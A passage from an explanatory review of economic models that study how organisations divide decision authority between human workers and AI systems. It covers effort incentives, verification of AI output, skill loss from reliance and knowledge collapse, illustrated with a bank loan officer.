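Head office can restore some of her effort by giving her the formal authority. She then chooses her favourite whenever she is informed, and head office's information matters only when she has found nothing. Her first-order condition becomes (1 − βE)b = g′(e). With E at 0.7 and β at 0.5, she chooses an effort of 0.65 instead of 0.3. However, head office has to accept her favourite, worth αB to it, even when it could have had its own.

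### Choosing between the officer and the AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation's choice between a human and an AI decision-maker. The AI identifies the payoffs with probability E, at no extra cost, and everyone knows E. The organisation first assigns the final decision to the human or the AI, and the human then chooses her effort. The side without the final decision reports its findings, and the other side chooses. An informed AI chooses what is best for the organisation, while an informed human chooses the option she prefers.

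Athey and colleagues worry that people working under a good AI will "fall asleep at the wheel". Write e_H for the officer's effort when she has the decision and e_AI for her lower effort when the AI has it. Rearranging the paper's payoffs shows what the bank gains and loses by letting the AI decide:

gain = E × e_H × (1 − α)B

loss = (1 − E) × (e_H − e_AI) × αB

The bank gains when both the AI and the officer are informed, because the AI then picks the option the bank prefers instead of the one the officer prefers. It loses when the AI finds nothing and the officer hasn't searched hard enough to find something, as she would have if the decision had been hers.

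If the officer's interests match the bank's perfectly (α = 1), there is no gain, and she should decide. If E is at least as high as α, the AI should decide, no matter how hard she would work. Between these extremes, who should decide depends on how much harder she works when the decision is hers.

In another example with the same cost function, B = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.5. The officer's private benefit is now 0.8, so without AI she would be informed 80 percent of the time.

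| E | Effort if the officer decides | Bank's payoff | Effort if the AI decides | Bank's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.80 | 0.640 | – | – |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.632 | 0.64 | 0.610 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.680 | 0.40 | 0.660 |
| 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.752 | 0.24 | 0.758 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.856 | 0.08 | 0.906 |

The officer should decide as long as E is below two thirds. At an E of 0.6, the AI is informed 60 percent of the time and the officer 56 percent. The AI also shares the bank's aims and costs nothing to run, yet the bank still does better by leaving the decision with her. The working paper's simplified condition for these costs, 1 ≥ αβ, inverts the ratio of the two efforts and, as printed, would always favour the AI.

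### When a worse AI pays

When E is 0.2, the bank in the example does worse with the AI than without it, whoever decides, because the officer reduces her effort by more than the AI makes up for. If the officer decides, the bank benefits from the AI only when E is above 0.3.

Athey and colleagues prove that an organisation always prefers a more reliable AI if its interests differ enough from the worker's, or if the worker's effort responds weakly enough to the AI's quality. Otherwise, the organisation may choose a less reliable system than it could get, even when its interests match the worker's completely.

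This result holds only if the worker is fairly diligent, though. If the officer in the example would be informed only half the time without an AI, a more reliable AI would never reduce the bank's payoff, because she would have too little effort to withdraw.

The organisation may also accept a biased AI, which Athey and colleagues define as one that sometimes recommends a project that is worse for both sides. The bias has no effect on the officer's effort if the AI decides, but if she decides, she works harder because relying on the AI is less attractive. When E is 0.5 and a fifth of the AI's recommendations would earn the bank 0.75 and the officer nothing, her effort rises from 0.60 to 0.64 and the bank's payoff from 0.680 to 0.683. The bank makes this tiny gain only because the bad recommendations hurt her much more than they hurt the bank. The paper is purely theoretical and gives no example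 of a company doing this.

Athey and colleagues name the four combinations as follows.

| Who decides | A better AI pays | A worse AI pays |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Replacement AI | Unreliable AI |
| Human | Augmentation AI | Antagonistic AI |

Unreliable AI suits an organisation if its workers' aims are rather different from its own but it still needs their effort when the system finds nothing. Antagonistic AI is biased, which keeps a worker alert when their aims are close to the organisation's.

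### Which jobs keep their decision rights

If employers behave as the model assumes, they will give decisions to AI in some jobs and leave them with workers in others, even where the AI systems are equally good. Workers are most likely to keep a decision when their aims are close to the employer's, their effort depends on having the decision, and the AI often lacks the relevant facts. Athey and colleagues mention lorry drivers, who may handle unusual roadworks better than an AI, and hiring managers, who can see qualities in an applicant that are missing from the CV. But a driver may also detour to have lunch with a friend, and a manager may discriminate, which gives the employer a reason to let the AI decide.

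At the bank, the officer can probably add little to the AI's information on most small loans, so the model gives little reason to expect her to keep authority over them. She is more likely to keep it over a new scheme for local farmers, because much of the relevant information isn't in any database.

The officer's real authority depends heavily on whether she keeps the formal right to decide. When E is 0.7, she settles the choice 52 percent of the time if she holds that right and about 7 percent if the AI holds it. Yet the bank's payoff is almost the same either way, so she could lose the right if the AI improved slightly or α were slightly different. In the model, she keeps the right only while her effort is worth more to the bank than the control it gives up.

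When a worker loses a decision right, it may go to the boss rather than to the AI. *Strategic Automation and Decision-making Authority* (Dogan, Jacquillat and Yildirim, 2019) models how automation affects a firm's choice between centralising a decision and delegating it to a manager.

### Adjusting the AI's authority over time

In Athey and colleagues' model, the organisation assigns the decision once. Dixon instead proposes using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, to change the weight given to the AI's recommendation as new evidence arrives.

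Suppose the bank put the chance of a downturn at 20 percent last month. Allowing for how often downturns start and end, it expects 22 percent this month before seeing any new evidence. The AI reads the latest news and gives a downturn 70 percent. Dixon's rule multiplies the two figures for each state and rescales the results:

chance of a downturn = (0.70 × 0.22) ÷ (0.70 × 0.22 + 0.30 × 0.78) ≈ 0.40

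The bank then calculates a risk score, which Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk, by multiplying its uncertainty, one plus a measure of how far its belief has just moved, and its expected loss. If only a downturn causes losses and the previous month's belief was steady, the score roughly triples in this example. A higher score increases the penalty for giving weight to the AI, so the policy tends to shift weight back to the officer's independent assessment. The AI's stated confidence has no effect unless it changes something else in the calculation.

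Dixon proves that an optimal policy exists in this set-up, and that the bank's current belief about the hidden state of the economy contains everything the bank needs from past evidence. In two other theorems, Dixon assumes most of the conclusion. Dixon assumes that a higher risk score makes extra delegation less attractive, then concludes that the AI's authority never rises with the score. Dixon likewise assumes that better evidence makes extra delegation more attractive, then concludes that authority never falls as evidence improves.

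The policy also did well in Dixon's simulated financial markets, scoring higher than five simpler rules in three of four settings. In the fourth, where the AI was persistently poor, a rule that pulled decisions towards the reference process scored slightly higher. The scores penalise giving an AI authority when risk is high, which favours a policy designed to avoid that. Investment returns were more mixed. With an AI that became unreliable, the policy earned an average of 5.6 percent a year, while following the AI alone lost 2.5 percent. With a consistently reliable AI, the policy earned 6.1 percent and the AI alone 8.9 percent.

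Dixon's model doesn't let people choose how hard to work, so the reference recommendation stays equally good however little weight it gets. But Athey and colleagues' reasoning suggests that an officer whose figure counts for only a quarter of the result will probably put less work into it. By the time the bank shifts the weight back to her, her assessments may have become worse.

### Extending the theory to human–AI pairs

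Espinal Maya (2026), in *From Automation to Augmentation*, claims to extend Aghion and Tirole's theory to pairs of humans and AI systems. However, the main model treats the allocation of decision authority as one of five features of workplace design, along with others such as the AI's interface and the stress of the job, and assumes that improving any of them makes AI more productive. It does not model a boss's decision whether to overrule a worker or how much effort the worker chooses to make in response.

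Espinal Maya calls a workplace "human-centric" if improving each of its features would raise productivity. The model already assumes this for every workplace, so the definition excludes none. A more substantial result is that firms maximise profit by going beyond a design centred on automation when AI can enhance enough of their workers' skills. This result also depends on assumptions about how design and skills combine.

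The paper describes decision authority as the main constraint on the move to human-centred work. But only 14 of the 120 papers in its literature review address decision authority, and its data on 6,799 Colombian manufacturers use general management practices as a proxy for workplace design. The claim is therefore a hypothesis, which Espinal Maya's proposed 36-question survey might help to test. The paper also cites Athey and colleagues to explain why firms give workers too little authority. Their result supports the opposite conclusion, since in it an organisation leaves the decision with the human because it needs the human's effort.

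*AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) starts from a different theory, about how a strategist gets others to follow a plan. In this model, AI needs less formal authority in the areas where its analysis is better. If people willingly follow good analysis, an AI could settle many decisions without anyone giving it the right to. The result depends on the assumption that AI does well where data are plentiful and is less credible where decisions depend on judgement.

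### What the incentive models assume

The models by Aghion and Tirole and by Athey and colleagues assume that effort matters and that workers put in less of it when it is less likely to affect the decision. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* provides some experimental support for the second assumption. It found that people in an online fact-checking task put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions.

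A weak AI can make decisions worse even if everyone works as hard as before. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat the AI's signal as new information when it partly repeats what they already know. If a loan officer and the AI have both read the same credit report, she may count its contents twice. When the overlap is moderate, the best policy is to withhold the AI until it is good enough. When the overlap is high, giving the officer AI assistance is never the best policy, and the organisation should switch directly from human to AI decisions. A bank whose results get worse after it introduces AI therefore needs to know whether its officers are examining applications less carefully or double-counting information. Giving officers more authority might restore their effort, but it would not stop the double-counting.

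The protection of decision rights also depends on a credible promise not to interfere. If head office tells the officer that the choice is hers but overrules her whenever her choice differs from its AI's recommendation, she will soon work as little as if she had no authority. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy doubted that a boss can give up the power to overrule.

Aghion and Tirole describe several things that make such a promise believable, and AI may weaken at least one of them, the boss's overload. Subordinates know that a busy boss will often have to rely on their work, so in the model it is always best for a firm to overload its bosses somewhat. An AI that reads every proposal for head office removes the overload, and the officers lose that reason to believe they will get their way. A boss can still build a reputation for intervening only in important matters, but this takes patience and repeated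 dealings with her staff. Choosing an unreliable AI commits the bank only until it buys a better one.

Finally, the AI in Athey and colleagues' model can be mistaken or biased, but it has no aims that compete with the organisation's. Park cites an older economic result that delegation is efficient only if the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. A vendor's training can give a system leanings that the bank did not choose. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds that future AI agents may act for other people or organisations whose objectives are unknown.

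Even a moderate difference in aims can change who should decide. In the earlier example with an E of 0.9, the bank does better if the AI decides, provided the AI chooses the best scheme for the bank. If the AI's choices were worth less than about 87 percent as much to the bank as the best scheme, and the officer's benefit from them stayed the same, the officer should decide. The bank might not notice the shortfall, because an officer working under that AI would be informed only 8 percent of the time.

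## Checking models: when accepting AI output unread is rational

In the incentive models, the officer works less because someone may overrule her. She can also give up decisions that nobody is trying to take from her, if checking the AI's work takes more effort than it is worth to her. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this choice. The worker in the model reasons perfectly and knows how often the AI is right, but may still accept its output unread.

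### Delegating and checking

Suppose the officer's task is to assess each loan application and reach the right decision. She chooses a delegation level d, the share of applications she passes to the AI, and a verification effort s, the work she puts into checking its output before accepting it. Both lie between 0 and 1. If she finds an error, she discards the AI's output and assesses the application herself.

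Her own work is right with probability p_w and the AI's with probability p_a. When she checks with effort s, she notices an AI error with probability φ(s), which starts at zero and rises more and more slowly. The probability of a right decision is

success = (1 − d)p_w + d·p_a + d(1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w

The three terms cover the files she does herself, the files the AI gets right, and the AI errors she catches and corrects. Doing the task herself costs her C_w, checking costs her C_v(s), and running the AI costs C_a:

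cost = (1 − d)C_w + d[C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a)φ(s)C_w]

The officer and the bank put different values on the same results:

officer's payoff = b_W × success − ℓ_W × failure − cost

bank's payoff = b_I × success − ℓ_I × failure − ξ × cost

Here b is the benefit of a right decision, ℓ is the loss from a wrong one, and ξ is the weight the bank gives to the officer's costs, for example because it must pay more for a heavier workload. She chooses d and s to maximise her own payoff. Huang and colleagues define her "worker quality" as the bank's payoff from those choices. If her payoff and the bank's were identical, giving her an AI could never lower her quality, because she could always work as she did before.

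### A worked case

Huang and colleagues chose their default values to make the effects visible and did not estimate them from data. A right decision gains the worker 8 and the institution 14, while a wrong one loses them 6 and 12 respectively. The institution's weight on the worker's costs is 0.3. The worker is right 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent, and the AI costs nothing to run. Suppose the officer's cost of doing the task herself is 2.

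| | Officer's payoff | Bank's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Officer does the task | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| AI does it, unchecked | 3.1 | 4.9 |

By delegating, the officer loses 1.4 through worse decisions but saves 2 in work. The bank loses 2.6 and saves only 0.6. The bank requires a quality of 6.4. The officer met that requirement comfortably before she had the AI, but now she falls short of it.

She could delegate and check, but that depends on how good she is at it. The default detection function is

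φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2as),

where a is her checking ability, and effort s costs her s. Finding an error is worth 8.5 to her: a 75 percent chance of turning a wrong decision into a right one, which is worth 14, minus the 2 it costs to redo the task. Since 35 percent of the AI's outputs are wrong, the first bit of checking brings in 0.35 × 8.5 × 2a, or 5.95a, per unit of effort, and costs 1. With an ability of 0.1, she would get back about 0.6 for every 1 she spent, so she does not check at all. She still signs every decision but no longer makes it.

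Checking begins to pay once her ability exceeds about 0.17. From there, her effort rises gradually from zero.

| Checking ability | Verification effort | AI errors found | Bank's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 4.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 8% | 5.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 25% | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 42% | 7.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.72 | 59% | 8.6 |

The bank does better than it did without AI only if the officer's ability is above about 0.38. Officers with abilities between 0.17 and 0.38 check the AI's output, but too little to make up for its lower accuracy. The last two rows also show that two officers who work equally hard at checking can find very different shares of the errors.

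### Why behaviour can switch abruptly

For a given verification effort, the officer's payoff is a weighted average of her payoffs from doing a file herself and from delegating it, with d as the weight on delegating. An average is highest when all the weight is on the better option. If delegation gives her 3.1 and her own work 2.5, delegating half the files gives her 2.8, which is worse than delegating all of them. The best delegation level is therefore 0 or 1, unless the two payoffs are equal.

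A small change in the AI's accuracy can then change how our officer handles every file. If the AI were right 60 percent of the time, delegating would give her 2.40, and she would do every file herself. At 61 percent, it would give her 2.54, and she would delegate every file unchecked. That one-point improvement in the AI would reduce the bank's payoff from 6.9 to about 3.9.

A small change in the officer's ability can have the same effect. With the AI back at 65 percent, an officer with a checking ability of 0.1 does her own work if it costs her 1.39 and delegates everything if it costs her 1.41. Better checking ability can also make an officer switch to delegating. An officer whose own work costs her only 1 does every file herself until her checking ability reaches about 0.35, then delegates everything and checks it with an effort of 0.75. She finds 35 percent of the AI's errors, and the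 bank's payoff drops from 7.2 to 7.0.

The switch is sharp only because the payoff is linear in d. When Huang and colleagues add a cost of 0.1d² for fitting AI into the work, officers with low checking ability move from no delegation to full delegation as the cost of their own work rises from 1.4 to 1.6, so delegation rises steeply instead of jumping. Varying the difficulty of the tasks also smooths the averages, since a worker may delegate hard files and keep easy ones. A bank with hundreds of officers might therefore see only a gradual change in its totals, even if every officer switched overnight on each type of loan.

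### Who gains and who loses

In this model, everyone is right equally often before AI, so an officer's quality depends only on how much effort her own work takes. With AI, it also depends on how well she can check the AI's output.

| Cost of own work | Checking ability | What she does with AI | Bank's payoff before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | Her own work | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | Delegates, no checking | 6.9 | 4.9 |
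| 2 | 0.5 | Delegates and checks | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | Delegates and checks | 6.3 | 6.9 |

The officer in the last row used to miss the required 6.4 and now meets it, while the officer in the second row no longer does, though both are better off by their own reckoning.

More accurate AI can lower the bank's payoff from some officers. Suppose the AI's accuracy rises from 65 to 70 percent. The officer in the second row was already delegating without checking, so the bank's payoff from her rises from 4.9 to 6.2. The officer in the first row had been doing her own work, but now finds it worthwhile to delegate without checking. The bank's payoff from her falls from 7.2 to 6.2, which is below the required standard. The AI would have to be right about 74 percent of the time for the bank's payoff from her to return to 7.2.

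A more accurate AI also makes checking less rewarding, because there are fewer errors to find. For an officer whose own work has a disutility of 2, checking becomes worthwhile at an ability of 0.17 if the AI is right 65 percent of the time, but she needs an ability of 0.59 if it is right 90 percent. The remaining errors are therefore less likely to be caught.

### What the bank could change

Huang and colleagues analyse training, payment for good results and payment for checking. They find that improving workers' checking is usually a cheaper way to bring them up to the standard than making their own work more efficient. This assumes that a unit of either ability costs the same, although the two scales are arbitrary. Our officer is an exception even on that assumption, because her checking ability would have to rise by 0.20, from 0.1 to 0.3, while her efficiency would have to rise by only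 slightly more than 0.12 on the paper's scale. A gain of 0.12 would cut the cost of her own work from 2 to 1.4, and any larger gain would make her do the files herself.

Paying for good results works for some officers and wastes money on others. Suppose the bank passes 1 unit of its benefit from each right decision to the officer. An officer whose own work costs her 1.45 and whose checking ability is 0.1 stops delegating, and the bank's payoff rises from 4.9 to 6.3. Our officer takes the bonus and continues to delegate unchecked, so the bank's payoff falls to about 4.3. Stopping her from delegating unchecked would take a bonus of 6, which would leave the bank with only 2.4.

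If the bank could observe how much effort the officer puts into checking, it could reward that effort directly. A reward of 0.2 per unit of effort lowers the ability at which checking becomes worthwhile from 0.17 to 0.13, which is still above our officer's ability. Effort is also hard to observe, because an officer can leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it. Paying her for each seeded error she catches would be harder to game.

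### An illustration with X-rays

Huang and colleagues show how real records could supply the model's parameter values, using Collab-CXR, a dataset of chest X-ray diagnoses by 33 clinicians with and without AI. They fit the model to one clinician and 38 cases, and count a diagnosis as right only if it matches the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician alone was right in 44.7 percent of the cases, the AI alone in 36.8 percent, and the clinician with AI in 39.5 percent. From these figures they infer that the clinician caught 9.3 percent of the AI's errors. The fitted model predicts that this clinician would choose to work without the AI.

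The percentages correspond to 17, 14 and 15 cases out of 38, so the estimate of checking ability depends on a single case. The clinician took longer with the AI than without it, and the fitted model shows a time saving only after Huang and colleagues subtract an estimate of the time spent on the interface. They also leave out cases in which the clinician rejected a correct AI diagnosis, because their model does not include that mistake. The experimental design fixed when the clinician saw the AI's output, so the data cannot be used to test whether anyone switches abruptly between working alone and delegating. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration and do not claim that it validates the model.

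### An overseer who never learns how good the AI is

This model assumes that the officer knows the AI's accuracy. If an officer whose own work costs her 1 believes that the AI is right 70 percent of the time when the true figure is 65 percent, she delegates without checking, and the bank gets 4.9 instead of 7.2. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) shows that experience may never correct such a mistake.

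In De Véricourt and Gurkan's model, the overseer does not know whether the machine is better or worse than she is. In each case, she and the machine both judge whether to act, for example by ordering a biopsy, and she makes the final choice. She finds out whether the machine was right only if she acts, and she ignores the cases in which she didn't. They call this verification bias.

Suppose the officer screens 1,000 applications for fraud, and 50 are fraudulent. She doesn't know whether she has a good AI, which flags 45 of the 50 and 190 of the honest applications, or a poor one, which flags 35 and 380. In fact she has the good one. While she trusts it, she investigates what it flags, and finds 45 frauds and 190 false alarms. The false alarms lower her trust. The 760 honest applications it correctly passed over should raise it again, but she never looks at those. Eventually she starts to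 rely on her own judgement and investigates the applications she finds suspicious. She sees that the AI was right to pass over some of these, so her trust recovers and the cycle begins again. This continues indefinitely, so she keeps overruling the AI from time to time even though its judgements are more accurate than hers.

The opposite error can occur in lending, where most applicants would repay. Suppose 950 of 1,000 would, and the officer has a poor AI that recommends 665 of them, along with 20 of the 50 who would default. If she follows it, she sees 665 of 685 loans repaid. She never learns that the AI also rejected 285 applicants who would have repaid, so she may become permanently convinced that she has the better AI. Early defaults can instead lead her to recognise that it is poor.

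Which failure she risks depends on the share of cases that call for action. For AIs as accurate as these two, the formulas in de Véricourt and Gurkan's appendix imply that she wavers over whether to trust a good AI if the share is at most 38 percent, and may wrongly trust a poor one if it is above about 61 percent. Both failures disappear if she learns the outcome of every case, or if she draws the correct inferences from the cases whose outcome she does not see, though such inferences would be hard for a busy officer. The bank could help by investigating a random sample of the applications that nobody flagged.

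This makes override rates harder to interpret. ESMT Berlin (2023), the researchers' business school, points out that people who systematically override an algorithm are not necessarily averse to it. Their work setting may have kept them from learning how good it is.

### What the result depends on

Other assumptions also affect how likely unread acceptance is. Huang and colleagues treat the officer's success in redoing a task as independent of the AI's error, but an application that misleads the AI may well be difficult for her too. If she were right only 40 percent of the time on those applications, checking would become worthwhile at an ability of about 0.40 instead of 0.17. Huang and colleagues also assume there are no false alarms, so checking never leads her to reject a correct answer.

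Other omissions make the officer look more willing to delegate than she might be. The model assumes that she takes no professional pride in her work and doesn't mind signing an unread file. She gains only 0.6 from delegating, so if signing unread files bothered her by more than that, she would do the work herself. The model also leaves out any liability beyond the stated loss of 6. If her loss from a wrong decision exceeded 12, because the bank could dismiss her or a borrower could sue her, she would again do the work herself. The finding that unread acceptance can be rational is mathematically sound, but how many real officers it applies to depends on stakes that nobody has measured here.

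### From work quality to decision rights

The model measures the quality of work, and it can be interpreted as a model of decision rights only if the task is itself a decision over which the officer has formal authority. Drafting a letter to a borrower would also fit the equations, but she would lose no authority by delegating it. If the task is deciding on a loan, her formal authority stays the same whatever she chooses, because she still signs.

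Her real authority needs a measure that the paper does not supply. One candidate is the probability that a wrong answer from the AI would fail to get past her:

real authority = (1 − d) + dφ(s)

Her control is 1 if she does every file herself and 0 if she delegates everything unchecked. If she delegates everything and has a checking ability of 0.5, it is 0.42. Her override rate would be lower, at about 15 percent, because most of the AI's answers are right and she leaves them alone. She can have some control over a loan she approves if she would have stopped it had it been wrong.

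Quality and authority can then move in opposite directions. If the AI were right 80 percent of the time, our officer would delegate everything unchecked, and the bank's payoff would be 8.8, up from 6.9 when she did the work herself. Her real authority would still be zero, but a bank that tracked only quality would record an improvement.

A loss of decision rights also has to last to count as erosion, and nothing in the model ensures that it does. The officer decides afresh with each task, and if doing the work herself became easy enough, she would take back every file. Huang and colleagues hold both of her abilities fixed and leave out learning and loss of skill. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) suggests that this omission matters, because people who have found an assistant to be always right can sensibly copy its verdicts, but may learn less from it about judging for themselves than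 from one known to err. If the officer gets worse at checking while she approves files unread, or slower at doing the work herself, she will have even less reason to take the decisions back.

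## Models of repeated use: how reliance can weaken the ability to decide

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) drops the checking model's assumption that skill stays fixed. In its model, people get better with practice and worse without it, and they delegate more when the AI does better than they do. Because skill and delegation affect each other, small differences in where two officers start can lead to very different abilities, even though the same rules apply to both. This is called path dependence.

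### How skill and delegation change together

Suppose a loan officer handles a steady stream of similar applications. Her skill θ lies between 0, the level she would fall back to without any practice, and 1, the best possible unaided performance. Her delegation level is now written p, and the AI's own skill is θ_a. The expected loss on a file is the square of the shortfall from perfect skill, so an officer with a skill of 0.4 has a loss of 0.36. Two equations describe how fast her skill and her delegation change:

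change in θ = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

change in p = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θ_a)²]

In the equation for skill, (1 − p)(1 − θ) is what she learns from the files she does herself. She learns more when she does more files and when she has more left to learn. The term Δpθ is what she forgets by delegating the rest, and Δ sets the strength of this decay. In the equation for delegation, the bracket compares her loss with the AI's. If hers is larger, she delegates more, and κ sets how quickly she reacts. She considers only who does better now and does not plan ahead.

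The factors θ(1 − θ) and p(1 − p) keep θ and p between 0 and 1. Huang and Vishnoi chose them for mathematical reasons and do not claim that human learning has exactly this form.

### One outcome or two

If head office fixes the delegation level, the officer's skill settles at a single value, wherever it started:

long-run skill = (1 − p) ÷ (1 − p + Δp)

With a decay strength of 2, an officer who must delegate 20 percent of her files ends up with a skill of 0.67. If she must delegate a third of them, her skill falls to 0.5, and if she must delegate half, it falls to 0.33. She loses all her skill only if she must delegate every file.

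If the officer adjusts her delegation herself, there are two stable outcomes. Either she reaches a skill of 1 and stops using the AI, or she delegates everything and her skill falls to 0. The model also has a saddle point between these outcomes, where neither skill nor delegation changes but any small disturbance can grow. With an AI skill of 0.5 and a decay strength of 2, this point is at a skill of 0.5 and a delegation level of one third. There, the officer is as good as the AI, so she has no reason to change how much she delegates, and practice exactly offsets forgetting. If she delegates slightly more, her skill falls below the AI's, which leads her to delegate even more.

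A boundary runs through the saddle and divides the starting points that lead to high skill from those that lead to low skill. With Huang and Vishnoi's default reaction speed of 3, solving the equations numerically puts an officer with a skill of 0.4 on the boundary if she delegates about 24 percent of her files. An officer who starts with that skill and delegates 20 percent increases her delegation to about 25 percent, but then her skill overtakes the AI's and she gradually stops delegating. A colleague who starts with the same skill but delegates 30 percent also improves at first, to about 0.43. By then, however, she is delegating 40 percent of her files and forgetting faster than she learns, and she ends up delegating everything.

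### Why a better AI is riskier for skill

When the AI's skill is 0.8, the saddle moves to a skill of 0.8 and a delegation level of one ninth. To match this AI, an officer must keep her skill at 0.8, which requires handling eight of every nine files herself. The boundary falls for officers of every skill level. The table gives this boundary as the highest delegation level from which an officer still ends up with high skill.

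| Officer's starting skill | AI skill 0.5 | AI skill 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 24% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 43% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 62% | 11% |

Beginners can delegate the least before crossing the boundary, because the AI outperforms them by the widest margin and they have not yet built up their own skill. Experienced officers are safer, but they can also cross it if they delegate heavily enough.

The bank's results may look good for some time. An officer with a skill of 0.4 who delegates 30 percent of her files to an AI with a skill of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.33, compared with 0.36 if she worked alone. But she would have improved faster working alone. Her results fall behind what they would have been without AI after about a third of the time she would have needed to match the AI's skill through practice alone. Huang and Vishnoi prove that anyone who starts below the AI's skill permanently loses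 the advantage of delegating by the time practice alone would have brought them level with it. Practice alone takes about seven times as long to raise a skill of 0.4 to 0.8 as to 0.5, so a strong AI can keep the bank's results looking good for much longer. A manager who compares this year's results with last year's will miss the loss, which appears only when the results are compared with how the officers would have performed without AI.

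The size of that loss depends heavily on the model's assumption that everyone who practises eventually becomes perfect, while the AI stays at a fixed level below perfection. An officer who delegates everything to an AI with a skill of 0.8 has a small long-run loss of 0.04. That loss would disappear if the AI became as good as the best people, but she would still be unable to judge a loan.

A bank could push officers towards the better outcome by making delegation less attractive. If each delegated file carried a perceived penalty of 0.21, in the same units as the loss, officers would respond to an AI with a skill of 0.8 as if its skill were 0.5. An officer with a skill of 0.8 could then start by delegating 62 percent of files instead of 11 percent and still recover. The drawback is that officers would delegate less even while the AI does better work than they do.

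### What would count against the model

Huang and Vishnoi make three predictions. People who start above the boundary should drift towards more delegation and less skill, and those who start below it towards less delegation and more skill. Near the boundary, small early changes, such as delayed access to AI or required practice without it, should shift some people from the low-skill outcome to the high-skill one. A more capable AI should lower the boundary, so that more people end up with low skill.

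Their mechanism would be in doubt if a person's position relative to the estimated boundary did not predict how well she later works alone, if early reliance had no effect on later skill among people who started equally skilled, or if a change in the AI's capability did not move the boundary as predicted. Testing any of this requires officers to handle some randomly chosen files without AI. The files they choose to handle alone are a poor guide to their skill, since they may choose the easy ones.

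Huang and Vishnoi say they have not calibrated the model to human behaviour. Their only worked estimate uses invented data, in which a learner's delegation rises from 20 to 38 percent while her skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60. The two outcomes also appear in variants of the model with two skills, an AI that performs unevenly, or people who misjudge how good the AI is. This suggests that the result does not depend on one choice of equation, but it is not evidence that people behave this way.

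### Losing skill with open eyes

The officer in that model might choose differently if she could see what was coming. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, give the decision-maker full foresight and find that skill can decline anyway. In their model, a worker's output is

output = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

where S is her skill and u is how intensively she uses AI. The other letters have new meanings here: α is what the AI contributes whoever uses it, β is how much its contribution depends on her skill, and γ reflects that the easiest tasks go to the AI first. Her skill gradually moves towards (1 − u) times her full potential, so someone who uses AI half the time ends up with half the skill she could have had.

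Suppose α, β and γ are all 1, and the officer starts at her full potential, which is also 1. The gap between her skill and its new level halves about every 2.3 years, a speed Caosun and Aral use for illustration. The officer plans for a ten-year career and discounts the future at 10 percent a year. Her manager expects to stay for three years and discounts the future at 33 percent a year.

| | No AI | Officer chooses | Manager chooses |
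|---|---|---|---|
| AI use | 0 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Output at the start | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| Output in the long run | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Years until output is below 1 | – | 6.9 | 4.5 |
| Present value to the officer | 10.00 | 10.16 | 9.97 |

The officer knows she will eventually produce less than before, but accepts this because the gains come first. Caosun and Aral call this steady-state loss. They use "augmentation trap" only for cases in which the worker is worse off over her whole career than if AI had never arrived. A worker who decides for herself and values only her output never falls into the trap, because she could always have refused the AI. The manager's choice does put her in the trap, though by a small margin, and the manager will probably have left by the time output falls below its old level.

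Here the officer's future ability depends on who holds a separate right to decide how much AI she must use. If a manager with a short horizon holds that right, warning the manager about skill loss will not change the choice. Caosun and Aral suggest tying part of managers' pay to how their former staff's skills develop, much as some bonuses depend on results years later. They also find that workers would choose to use less AI if they value their skill outside the job, for instance because other employers would pay for it.

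Caosun and Aral also describe a permanent split like Huang and Vishnoi's, in which experienced workers reach their full potential and novices lose all their skill. It can arise when AI mainly replaces skill instead of adding to it. In their published example, however, the split occurs only if the decision-maker is short-sighted. The example places the dividing line at a third of full potential, which is where their equations put it for someone who gives no weight to the future. At their stated discount rate of 10 percent, a worker with no skill would produce a discounted total of 15 by leaving everything to the AI but 25 by practising without it, so a manager with foresight would not leave her unskilled.

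### When everyone's learning depends on everyone else's

An officer who stops practising also stops contributing to what her colleagues know. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community whose members need two kinds of knowledge. At the bank, general knowledge would include how droughts affect farm incomes, and context-specific knowledge would cover the particular farm applying for a loan. In the basic model, knowledge of the farm is worth nothing without the general knowledge to make sense of it.

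An officer's effort produces both. She learns about the applicant, and she adds a little to what all officers know. Her own addition is too small to affect her results, so she works only for the sake of the applicant in front of her. An AI that advises her on that applicant gives her less reason to work, and the shared stock of knowledge then receives less. The stock also goes out of date, because the world changes:

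next stock = 1 ÷ [Σ² + 1 ÷ (current stock + new contributions)]

The stock is measured as a precision, so a higher value means less uncertainty, and Σ² is the uncertainty that change adds in each period. If Σ² is 0.5, a stock of 1 stays at 1 as long as officers contribute 1 in each period. If AI leads them to halve their contributions, the stock falls to 0.86 in the next period and would eventually settle at 0.78 if contributions stayed at that level. In the model it falls further, because a smaller stock makes facts about a particular farm less useful, and officers then put in even less effort to learn them.

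This decline can continue until no general knowledge is left. The AI still gives accurate advice about each applicant, but nobody can make good use of it. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a more accurate AI makes this collapse possible from more starting points, and that beyond a certain accuracy it happens from all of them. Welfare can therefore be highest at an intermediate accuracy. They consider deliberately making the AI's recommendations less precise to keep people learning, and find that better sharing of what people learn always helps.

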